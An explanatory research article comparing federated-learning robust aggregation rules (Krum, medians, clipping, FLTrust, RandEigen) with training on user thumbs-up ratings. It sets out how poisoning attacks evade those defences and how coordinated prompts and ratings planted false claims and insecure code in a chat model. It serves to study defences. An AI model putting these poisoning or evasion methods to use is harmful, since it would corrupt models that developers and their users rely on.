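# Coordinated user feedback and federated poisoning: does robust aggregation protect a model that learns from ratings?

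## How client updates and user feedback change a model

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, compute changes to a shared machine-learning model on their own data, and a server combines these updates. The server never sees the data, so a malicious client can send it any numbers. Researchers have responded with robust aggregation, which combines updates using rules, such as taking a median, whose results a minority of bad updates cannot move far.

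Chat assistants also learn from their users, who write prompts and rate the answers with a thumbs up or down. The developer later trains the model on some of those ratings. In a feedback campaign, several people, or one person with several accounts, coordinate prompts and ratings to change the model. Whether the defences from federated learning would help against such a campaign depends on how federated learning and training on ratings each turn a person's contribution into a change in the model.

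Client updates and user feedback both change a model's parameters in the same way. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In a language model, they determine the probability of each possible next piece of text. A loss is a formula that scores the model's performance on an example, with lower scores being better. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, set by the learning rate, from the parameters. For example, with a single parameter $w = 2$ and the loss $(w-5)^2$, the gradient is $2(2-5) = -6$, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves $w$ to 2.6. The update is the change in $w$, +0.6.

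### One round of federated averaging

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term federated learning and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They were thinking of phones, where a keyboard that predicts the next word should learn from what people type, but that text includes passwords and private messages.

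A round begins with the server, which holds the current parameters $w_t$. It picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them a copy. Client $k$ splits its $n_k$ local examples into small batches and takes one gradient step per batch,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell$ the loss and $b$ the batch. It may go through its data several times. Then it sends the resulting parameters $w^k_{t+1}$ back, and the server takes an average weighted by the amount of data:

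$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1},$$

with $n$ the total number of examples that the selected clients hold. Averaging the parameters comes to the same thing as averaging the updates $w^k_{t+1} - w_t$ and adding the result to $w_t$.

Suppose three clients have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates to one parameter are +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1. The server moves that parameter by 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.06 = +0.04. If the smallest client sends +40 instead of +0.4, the parameter moves by +4, because the formula doesn't limit how far one client can move it.

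Clients train locally to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps between exchanges, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending one gradient per round. They also designed the method for clients whose data differ in kind and amount, since no one person's typing represents everyone's. The averaging step needs neither the raw examples nor the sender's identity, and they suggested that updates could travel through an anonymising network. They mentioned clients that send corrupted updates as a problem for real deployments but did not study it.

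### From a rating to a training record

A user types a prompt $x$, and the model samples an answer $y$, drawing each piece of text at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The user then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, which gives a label $f$ of +1 or −1. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as a collection of these triples $(x, y, f)$. The user chooses the prompt and the label, but the model always writes the answer. If a product instead shows two answers and asks which is better, the record is a preference pair.

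Developers usually store more than the rated answer. When a user rates a ChatGPT response, OpenAI can use the entire conversation for training, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic keeps the whole related conversation with its assistant Claude for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Google keeps reviewed Gemini feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the account, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Removing the link protects privacy, but it also removes the clearest evidence that fifty ratings came from one account, unless the developer counts each account's ratings beforehand or keeps some substitute for the ID.

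The developer then pools the records with those of other users and with data from paid annotators. In an early example, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's InstructGPT models partly from prompts that customers had submitted, using at most 200 prompts per user ID. The customers supplied only prompts, and a team of 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, judged the answers. With a thumbs button, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer.

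### Reward models

InstructGPT's training had three steps. Contractors wrote example answers, and the developers trained the model on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. Contractors then ranked several sampled answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the developers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the developers used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In this step, the model tried out answers, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can repeat the last two steps with new comparisons of the latest model's answers.

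A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer as input and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. To learn it from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce preferences. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

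The probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and an advantage of 1 gives about 73%. For a preference pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the reward model's loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. If the preferred answer already leads by 1, the loss is about 0.31. A label flip, which reverses the pair, raises the loss to about 1.31, and training then moves the two rewards closer together.

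The reinforcement-learning step searches for parameters $\theta$ that make the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

as large as possible. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen copy from before the step, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from that copy. A rating therefore acts at second hand. It changes the reward model, the reward model scores thousands of new answers that no user has rated, and those scores change the assistant.

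A reward model may not learn what raters meant to reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for Meta's assistant, trained to predict "love" reactions from a million conversations, 100,000 of which had one. Manual review showed that people gave the reaction to encouraging messages, happy endings of conversations and factual answers that seemed correct. But the reward model gave high scores to warm, emotional farewells and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Meta's researchers judged it useful only for tone and style.

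### Training on preferences without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. For any reward $r$, the objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. Writing $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for the reward implied by the model itself, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) on one pair is

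$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A gradient step on this loss changes the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

The last bracket makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ weights that change. When training starts, the model equals its frozen copy, so every implied reward is zero, the weight is 0.5, and a flipped label produces exactly the opposite push. Later in training, a pair whose label agrees with the model's ordering by a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12, while a pair whose label contradicts it by the same margin has a weight of 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important for keeping the model from degenerating. It is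 awkward for a developer worried about false labels, because a label that contradicts what the model has learned from everyone else pushes harder than one that agrees.

DPO needs pairs, and a thumbs button yields single verdicts. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a loss for that case, with the economic theory of how people perceive gains and losses as its model. Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for DPO's implied reward $\hat r(x,y)$ divided by $\beta$, which leaves the logarithm alone. The KTO loss is then

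$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D - \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta (r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{after a thumbs up,}\\ \lambda_U - \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta (z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{after a thumbs down.} \end{cases}$$

The baseline $z_0$ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its frozen copy. In practice, the training code estimates it by pairing each prompt with an answer to a different prompt from the same small batch, so the effect of one rating depends slightly on whose records share its batch. The constant $\beta$, 0.1 by default, controls how quickly the loss levels off. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count.

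Those weights matter when one kind of rating is scarce. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the desirable and undesirable examples have roughly equal total weight. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, they would count each desirable example 10 to 15 times as much. Someone who adds ratings of the scarcer kind then gets more influence per rating. KTO matched or beat DPO on quality in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples. Single ratings are also cheaper and more plentiful than pairs, which makes the method attractive for a deployed product.

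KTO also treats surprising labels differently. Its updates shrink towards zero for answers whose implied reward is very high or very low, which Ethayarajh and colleagues think gives some protection against mislabelled data. This protection is limited because the implied reward measures change since the start of training. At the start, it is zero for every answer, however false, so all ratings of the same kind have equal weight. A rating of a bad answer loses weight only after other training examples have lowered that answer's implied reward.

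When raters disagree about the same two answers, KTO with equal weights favours the answer that the majority of labels favour. DPO usually does too, but it can leave the minority's answer more probable if the frozen copy favoured that answer strongly enough. With a 60–40 split and $\beta = 0.1$, the copy would have to give the minority's answer about 58 times the probability of the other. The majority is counted in labels, so a hundred labels from one account weigh as much as one label each from a hundred people.

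### What developers disclose

The large assistants take in feedback from the public. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT and Codex conversations unless the user opts out, Anthropic trains on Claude chats if the user allows it, and Google uses saved Gemini activity, including feedback. Chats with one model can also be used to train another. Google's public training summary for Gemma 4, a model with downloadable weights, lists Gemini chats among its training data.

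Rating an answer often overrides a user's choice to keep conversations out of training. OpenAI can train on a ChatGPT conversation that a user rates thumbs up or down, even if the user has opted out. Submitting feedback on Gemini sends Google the last 24 hours of chats, even when the activity setting is off. Anthropic does not train on its business customers' data by default, but may do so when they use the feedback button. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* makes a similar exception for Gemini Notebook, though not for Workspace customers. Someone who wants a particular exchange in the training pool can put it forward by rating it.

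The weight given to ratings is harder to find out. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually open, describes reinforcement learning with several separately weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT‑4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further signal, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. GPT‑4o had received five major updates in about a year.

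Other products update their models much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests code as programmers type and handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the model learns to show nothing when $p$ is below 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the same company releases a new version of its coding agent as often as every five hours. Each version is trained on billions of tokens of user interactions and tested for regressions before release.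 Both products derive the reward from what users do with the code, so neither needs a thumbs button. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call their approach unusual and contrast it with that of providers that train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a model every few months.

Disclosures required by European law reveal little about ratings. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum that developers of general-purpose models must publish. The user data section of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that interactions with ChatGPT and Codex may be used in training. It does not give the number of conversations or ratings, their weight or the training schedule. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which assessed 80 such summaries, found that vague and incomplete information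 was a recurring problem. An outsider therefore cannot work out what share of the training signal a campaign of a given size would make up.

### Who computes the gradient

In federated averaging, the server receives one vector from each participant and never sees the participant's examples, whereas an assistant's developer receives the examples as readable text and computes every gradient with its own code. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, call this centralized arrangement the "centralization assumption" of current practice and argue for replacing it. In their federated version of DPO, each client computes an update from its own preference pairs and sends only that update to be averaged. A malicious rater in that system could ignore the pairs and send any vector they chose.

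Users of today's assistants cannot send the developer an update vector. The developer could still imitate federated learning by grouping feedback by account, computing a separate update from each account's feedback, and combining the updates with a median or another robust rule. The question is whether the guarantees researchers proved for vectors sent by clients would then limit what coordinated raters can teach the model.

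## Robust aggregation and the attacker it assumes

The attacker in those proofs is a Byzantine client, which may send the server any vector. It doesn't have to compute that vector by training on data, and it can coordinate with other malicious clients. Of the $n$ clients whose updates the server combines in a round, $f$ are Byzantine. The aggregation rule may assume an upper limit on $f$, but not which clients are Byzantine.

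Papers differ on how much this attacker can see. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, assume an attacker who knows the training procedure, the distribution of honest updates and everything else the server knows, except the random numbers the server draws. Some attacks need a copy of every honest update from the current round, while others need only the global models the server sends to its clients. Theorists prefer to assume the strongest attacker because a guarantee against it also covers weaker ones. Someone who can only write prompts and rate answers is weaker than a Byzantine client, so the guarantee would cover them too, as long as its other conditions hold.

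### The main rules

A plain average sets no limit on one client's influence, so robust rules replace it. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys and tests 17 defences, including the six below.

Krum picks a single client's update and discards the rest. For each update $g_i$, the server measures the squared distance to every other update, keeps the $n-f-2$ smallest and adds them up:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2,$$

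where $N_i$ is the set of those nearest neighbours. The update with the lowest score becomes the result. An honest update has $n-f-1$ honest companions, so its score is low if honest clients roughly agree. An outlier has at most $f-1$ accomplices beside it and must count distant honest updates to fill its quota. Krum requires $n > 2f+2$. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

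The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the $n$ values that clients sent for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two. The resulting vector may be one that no client sent. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the rest. If $k$ is at least $f$, any malicious value that remains lies between two honest ones.

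The geometric median looks at whole vectors. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\arg\min_v \sum_i \lVert v - g_i \rVert.$$

The ordinary mean minimises the total *squared* distance to the updates, which gives more distant updates a stronger pull. The geometric median minimises the total unsquared distance, so every update pulls equally hard, however far away it is. The server approximates this median through repeated weighted averaging because it has no simple formula.

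Norm clipping takes the least computation of the six. The server shrinks any update longer than a threshold $\tau$ to length $\tau$, then averages all the updates as usual. Clipping excludes no clients, but it limits each client's contribution to the average to at most $\tau/n$.

FLTrust relies on a small, clean dataset that the server holds. In each round, the server computes its own update $g_0$ from that data and gives every client a trust score $S_i$, the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$, with negative values set to zero. It then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes the weighted average:

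$$\frac{1}{\sum_j S_j} \sum_i S_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i.$$

The server gives no weight to an update that points away from its own, and making an update larger does not increase its influence. The method does not need most clients to be honest, because it bases trust on the server's data. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) object in *XFED* that federated learning forbids the server to store client data. This objection matters little for the developer of a chat assistant, who already has preference labels from paid annotators.

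### A worked example

Suppose ten clients send updates to one parameter. Eight are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The other two are attackers who want to lower the parameter. They can send −20 or 0.8, the lowest honest value.

| Rule | Attackers send −20 | Attackers send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −3.2 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, two values dropped at each end | 0.95 | 0.95 |
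| Krum, with $f = 2$ | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Clipping at 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| FLTrust, with a server update of 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a single parameter, the geometric median is the same as the median. The median gives 0.95 in both cases because it depends on how many values lie on each side of the middle, not how far away they are. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its six nearest neighbours. An attacker at −20 has one accomplice at distance zero, but the other five neighbours are more than 20 away, so its score is above 2,000, compared with 0.08 for an honest update of 1.0. Clipping turns each −20 into −1.2, which still pulls the average well below the honest one. FLTrust looks perfect here only because a single number has no direction except its sign.

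These rules cannot distinguish attackers who send 0.8 from an honest client that sent the same value. The trimmed mean drops two of the three 0.8s, regardless of who sent them. But by sending 0.8, the attackers lose most of their influence. They move the plain mean by only 0.04, compared with 4.2 when they sent −20. They move Krum's result by 0.1, because the cluster of low values gives 0.9 the closest neighbours.

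### What a robust rule promises

A standard definition makes this limit precise. For $f < n/2$, an aggregation rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ vectors and any subset $S$ containing $n-f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert g_i - \bar g_S \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar g_S$ is the average of the vectors in $S$. Whichever $n-f$ clients turn out to be the honest ones, the squared distance between the result and their average is at most $\kappa$ times their own variance. The attackers' vectors don't appear on the right-hand side, so the attackers cannot raise the limit.

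In the example, the honest variance is 0.015. The median misses the honest average by 0.05, so its squared error is 0.0025, one sixth of the variance. When the attackers send 0.8, Krum's squared error is two thirds of the variance. When they send −20, the plain mean's squared error is nearly 1,200 times the variance, and they could make it as large as they like, so no $\kappa$ works for the plain mean.

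Krum, both medians and the trimmed mean satisfy the definition for suitable values of $\kappa$. Clipping at a fixed threshold does not, because if all honest clients sent the same number, their variance would be zero and the rule would have to return exactly that number, but the attackers' clipped values would still shift the average. FLTrust also falls outside the definition, because its result depends on the server's data as well as the clients' vectors.

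Robust aggregation limits how far the result can lie from the honest clients' average, but the limit scales with how much those clients differ, so the result may still be far off if they disagree widely. The limit also applies to distance in parameter space, and Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) point out in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that a small change in the parameters can still cause a large change in the model's error rate.

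### Attacks inside the honest spread

Malicious updates are hard to defend against when they resemble honest ones, and several attacks in Zhang and colleagues' survey are designed to exploit this. The Min-Max attack moves its update as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the example, this gives exactly 0.8. An attack called A Little Is Enough shifts every parameter by $z$ standard deviations of the honest updates. The formula for $z$ gives about 0.25 when 10 of 50 clients are attackers and about 1.4 when 24 are. The Mimic attack copies one honest client's update, which gives that client's data extra influence at the expense of everyone else's.

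In an inner product manipulation attack, the attackers send a negative multiple of the honest updates. A robust rule keeps the result close to the honest average, but when that average is small compared with the spread of the updates, the result can still point in the opposite direction, and training then makes the model worse.

Small shifts can also add up over many rounds if they keep the same direction. Xie and colleagues tracked two earlier attacks against a trimmed mean and found that, for much of the training, more than a third of the malicious changes reversed sign from one round to the next, so the attacks largely cancelled themselves out. In their own attack, PoisonedFL, the malicious clients choose a random pattern of increases and decreases at the start and keep to it. They regularly check whether the model's change over the last 50 rounds matches the pattern more often than chance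 would predict. If it doesn't, they conclude that a defence is removing their updates and send smaller ones.

### How the rules perform

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences and a plain mean on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They also varied how many training steps clients took between exchanges and whether all clients had the same mix of image classes, for a total of 2,040 settings.

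Eight of the attacks use updates crafted to degrade the model's accuracy. The other seven poison the training data, and sometimes also alter the client's training, so that the model learns a specific error. For these seven, the table gives the share of targeted images on which the model makes that error. All figures are percentages, averaged over attacks and settings.

| Rule | Accuracy under crafted updates, digits | Accuracy under crafted updates, photographs | Success of targeted attacks, digits | Success of targeted attacks, photographs |
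|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

Without attacks, average accuracy was 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on photographs. FLTrust came close to both figures under crafted updates. On digits, Krum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median did slightly worse than the plain mean, which has no robustness guarantee. The ranking changed under targeted attacks, where Krum was the best of these rules on photographs and clipping hardly helped.

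Differences between clients' data caused much of the damage. When clients took one step per round on digits, accuracy with the median under crafted updates was 91.9% if all clients had the same mix of digits, but only 52.3% if the mixes differed. With FLTrust, it fell from 95.4% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is reliable when clients' data differ. The share of attackers also matters. In their separate test on digits, raising it from 10% to 48% reduced accuracy by about 35% under Krum and about 1% under FLTrust.

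BadNets, one of the simplest attacks, was also among the most successful. Malicious clients add a small pattern to 20 of the 64 training images in each batch and relabel those images, so that the model learns to give the attacker's label to any image with the pattern. Averaged over all defences, this worked on 73.3% of targeted digits and 74.2% of targeted photographs, while accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 94.2%. Plain label flipping worked on only 26.6% of digits and 9.1% of photographs. The attackers in the benchmark who change only their data are the most similar to a person who writes prompts and ratings, and robust aggregation did not reliably stop them.

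### Vectors with a billion entries

Median-type rules are also weak in large models, because small shifts in many parameters add up. Suppose that honest updates vary independently in each of $d$ parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and that a fifth of the clients are attackers who shift every parameter down by 0.001. These values look ordinary in any one parameter and move its median by only about 0.0003. But the median vector moves by $\sqrt{d}$ times that distance. In a model with $2^{30}$ parameters, about a billion, $\sqrt{d} \approx 33{,}000$, so the vector moves by about 10, while honest updates have a standard deviation of only 0.001 in the same direction.

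An $(f,\kappa)$ guarantee allows this because it uses the variance summed over all parameters, which grows with their number, $d$. Lee and colleagues use a stricter measure, the variance of the honest updates in the single direction where it is largest. By that measure, the possible error of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median grows with $\sqrt{d}$. Stronger rules have an error limit that does not depend on $d$. The most efficient of them repeatedly find the direction in which the updates vary most and remove the updates that lie farthest out along it. Attackers who all push the same way create such a direction. Finding it used to take time proportional to at least $d^2$, which is impractical for a billion parameters.

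Lee and colleagues' rule, RandEigen, finds the direction with a fast randomised method, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of input values. It stops filtering when the result stabilises, so it needs no threshold estimated beforehand from clean data. It ran about 15 times faster than earlier filtering on vectors of 1,000 numbers and more than 300 times faster on vectors of over 8,000. It countered ten poisoning attacks on image and language models, including one designed to defeat rules of this kind, and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. The proof covers cases in which fewer than one vector in twelve is malicious, though the rule still worked in tests where 20% were.

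RandEigen also works in centralized training, which is how developers train chat assistants. But Lee and colleagues caution that an attack might succeed without moving any single update much, and they leave such attacks to future work. A feedback campaign aimed at one narrow behaviour could be such an attack.

### How strong real attackers are

Tests like these usually give the attacker a large share of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that an attacker of a production system could realistically control at most 0.01% of clients for crafted updates and 0.1% for poisoned data, which requires less access. Earlier papers on attacks that degrade the whole model had assumed 20% to 50%. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. To send crafted updates,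 the attacker would have to break into each phone's software, evade malware detection and keep up with changes to the app.

At the realistic shares, even plain averaging worked fairly well. Accuracy on photographs fell from 86.6% to 82.9% under crafted updates and to 85.1% under poisoned data. Crafted updates did more damage on a dataset of shopping records, where they cut accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. With clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, the loss was at most about one percentage point, and clipping did as well as the rules that need more computation. Limiting how much data each client could contribute was also highly effective against poisoned data. For a chat assistant, the equivalent would be a cap on the number of ratings per account.

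Random sampling explains much of this robustness. In the largest simulation, 0.01% of the 34,000 clients means three or four attackers, and the server picked 50 clients per round. An attacker therefore took part in about one round in 200, or two or three times during training. Sampling protects less when rounds are larger. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention production systems that combine up to 5,000 updates at once. At that size, the same 0.01% would put at least one attacker into about 39% of rounds, and a single attacker is enough to corrupt a plain average.

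They also assumed that providers already keep out fake accounts. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) traces much of the disagreement to this assumption. One group of papers studies genuine devices that an attacker has taken over, usually less than 1% of all clients, which fits well-protected systems such as Google's keyboard. Another group studies fake clients, often more than 10% of the total, which fits services where anyone can register. The paper adds a mixed case, in which the attacker takes over a few real devices and uses their data to make many fake clients more convincing.

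Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL by adding 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones. An attacker could simulate that many fake clients with phone emulators on a laptop. The attacker saw only the global models and didn't know which defence the server used. Across five datasets, eight defences and plain averaging, the final model was close to random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 cases. Mouri and colleagues removed the need for coordination during training. Their malware on each phone computes an honest update, shifts it in a preset direction and estimates from past global models how large a shift the defence will accept. The phones never communicate with each other, yet the attack got past eight defences. Raters who all follow one instruction would likewise need no further contact.

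*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the sceptics. Chen and colleagues tested attacks that plant a hidden behaviour, with 1% to 10% of clients malicious, clients selected at random, and devices that differed in speed and connection. Attacks that had succeeded almost everywhere under ideal conditions became erratic, and some visibly damaged the model. Several still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. The tests used only plain averaging, which most real platforms rely on. Of the 14 platforms and simulators the paper lists, three offer Krum or a related rule.

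The dispute is largely about how hard it is to control a participant. The 0.01% figure reflects the difficulty of breaking into phones, which a rater doesn't have to do. The 0.1% figure for poisoned data is a closer match, but it too assumes that the provider keeps out fake accounts.

### What the rules need

Robust aggregation rules assume that each participant contributes one vector. Krum counts neighbouring vectors and the median counts values, so both count a person with three accounts three times. For a chat assistant, the vectors would be per-user updates, which the developer can compute only if ratings stay linked to accounts.

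The rules also require most of the vectors that the server combines to come from honest clients, which is a stronger condition than most users being honest. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, about 3% of rounds will contain five or more attackers. Krum requires slightly more than a simple majority and tolerates at most three attackers among ten clients. FLTrust avoids this requirement only to the extent that the server's own data are a good guide to what clients should be teaching the model.

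Finally, robust aggregation depends on honest vectors resembling one another. Suppose three honest clients each raise a different parameter by 1 and leave the other two alone. The coordinate-wise median of their updates is zero for all three parameters, so the model learns nothing, whereas a plain average would keep a third of each change. Users of a chat assistant ask about very different things, so a median of their updates could erase a correction that only a few of them can make.

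## What prompts and ratings can teach a model

Hillel and colleagues at MIT and IBM Research tested whether an attacker can teach a chat assistant something new through its feedback buttons. This seems impossible because the buttons only let the attacker approve or reject text that the model has written. The attacker in the study chose prompts and ratings but could not directly change the training data, the model or the training code.

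### How approval reinforces a claim

The attacker picks a claim they want the model to repeat to other users, such as a false headline about a company. The model would almost never make that claim in reply to a plain question, so the attacker would have nothing to approve. Instead, the attacker writes a contrived prompt that contains the claim and leaves the model about equally likely to repeat it or give the true answer. The attacker gives a thumbs up to responses that repeat the claim and a thumbs down to those that give the true answer, then repeats this many times with small variations.

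A short calculation shows why even odds suit the attacker. Suppose the model makes the claim with probability $p$, and a single parameter $s$ sets that probability through $p = \sigma(s)$. Approving the claim raises $\log p$, which pushes $s$ up in proportion to $1-p$. Rejecting the truth lowers $\log(1-p)$, which pushes $s$ up in proportion to $p$. The claim appears in a fraction $p$ of the answers and the truth in the rest, so the average push per rating is proportional to

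$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

This is 0.5 when $p$ is 50%, but only 0.02 when $p$ is 1%. It also falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1, because approval cannot raise the probability of an answer the model always gives.

GPT-5 produced the claims in 43% of its answers to such prompts, Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, in 47%, and Zephyr, another model of that size, in 68%. Zephyr sometimes put other text around the claim, but this does not stop the attack from working, because training on an approved answer reinforces the whole answer.

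Other users will ask plain questions without the attacker's contrived prompt, so the attack succeeds only if the training generalises from that prompt to plain questions. To make this more likely, one variant adds the plain question to the end of the contrived prompt.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, mostly with KTO, a loss function for single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A script assembled the attacker's 200 examples from prepared statements to imitate a user's log, and the other 1,800 came from a public preference dataset. Under OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per user for InstructGPT, a single account could have supplied all of the attacker's examples.

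The first claim was that an invented animal lives in African jungles. The researchers had the model choose between a statement that treated the animal as real and one that denied it exists. The model picked the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had included the plain question. Since guessing would give 50%, the 51% result means that training had removed the model's preference for the truth without making it favour the claim.

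The second set of claims was invented financial news, such as a sudden fall in share prices. The model chose the false statement 34% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. When the researchers reduced the attacker's contribution to 100 examples and added 10,000 clean ones, the figure was still 73%. They argue that the high baseline makes their result conservative, since the attack had to overcome a noisy starting point. The baseline could equally have helped the attack, because a model that is already unsure may be easier to shift than one that reliably picks the truth.

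A third attack taught the model to write code that skips a security check when contacting a website. The model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions. After each of the three attacks, its score on a short test of general knowledge had barely changed.

### Open-ended answers and a different loss

People rarely ask an assistant to choose between two statements. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model mostly left out the planted claims and gave the kind of answer it had given before training. This held for datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, planted content appeared in 16% of answers, but few real campaigns could supply half of a product's feedback.

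Hillel and colleagues suspect that more ratings would close this gap, but their comparison experiment suggests that the contrived prompts are part of the problem. When they trained the model directly on plain questions with false answers, which a user cannot do, it gave the false answer to 93% of open questions. The model could learn the claims, then, but it learned them poorly from contrived prompts. Those prompts showed it both statements, as a multiple-choice question does, so training may have taught it to pick the claim when it sees it, but not to produce the claim without seeing it first.

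The researchers also used different training settings for the two kinds of test. For open-ended answers, they cut the learning rate to a fifth and made three passes over the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing under KTO. The settings behind the strong multiple-choice results may therefore have been too aggressive for a model that people would use.

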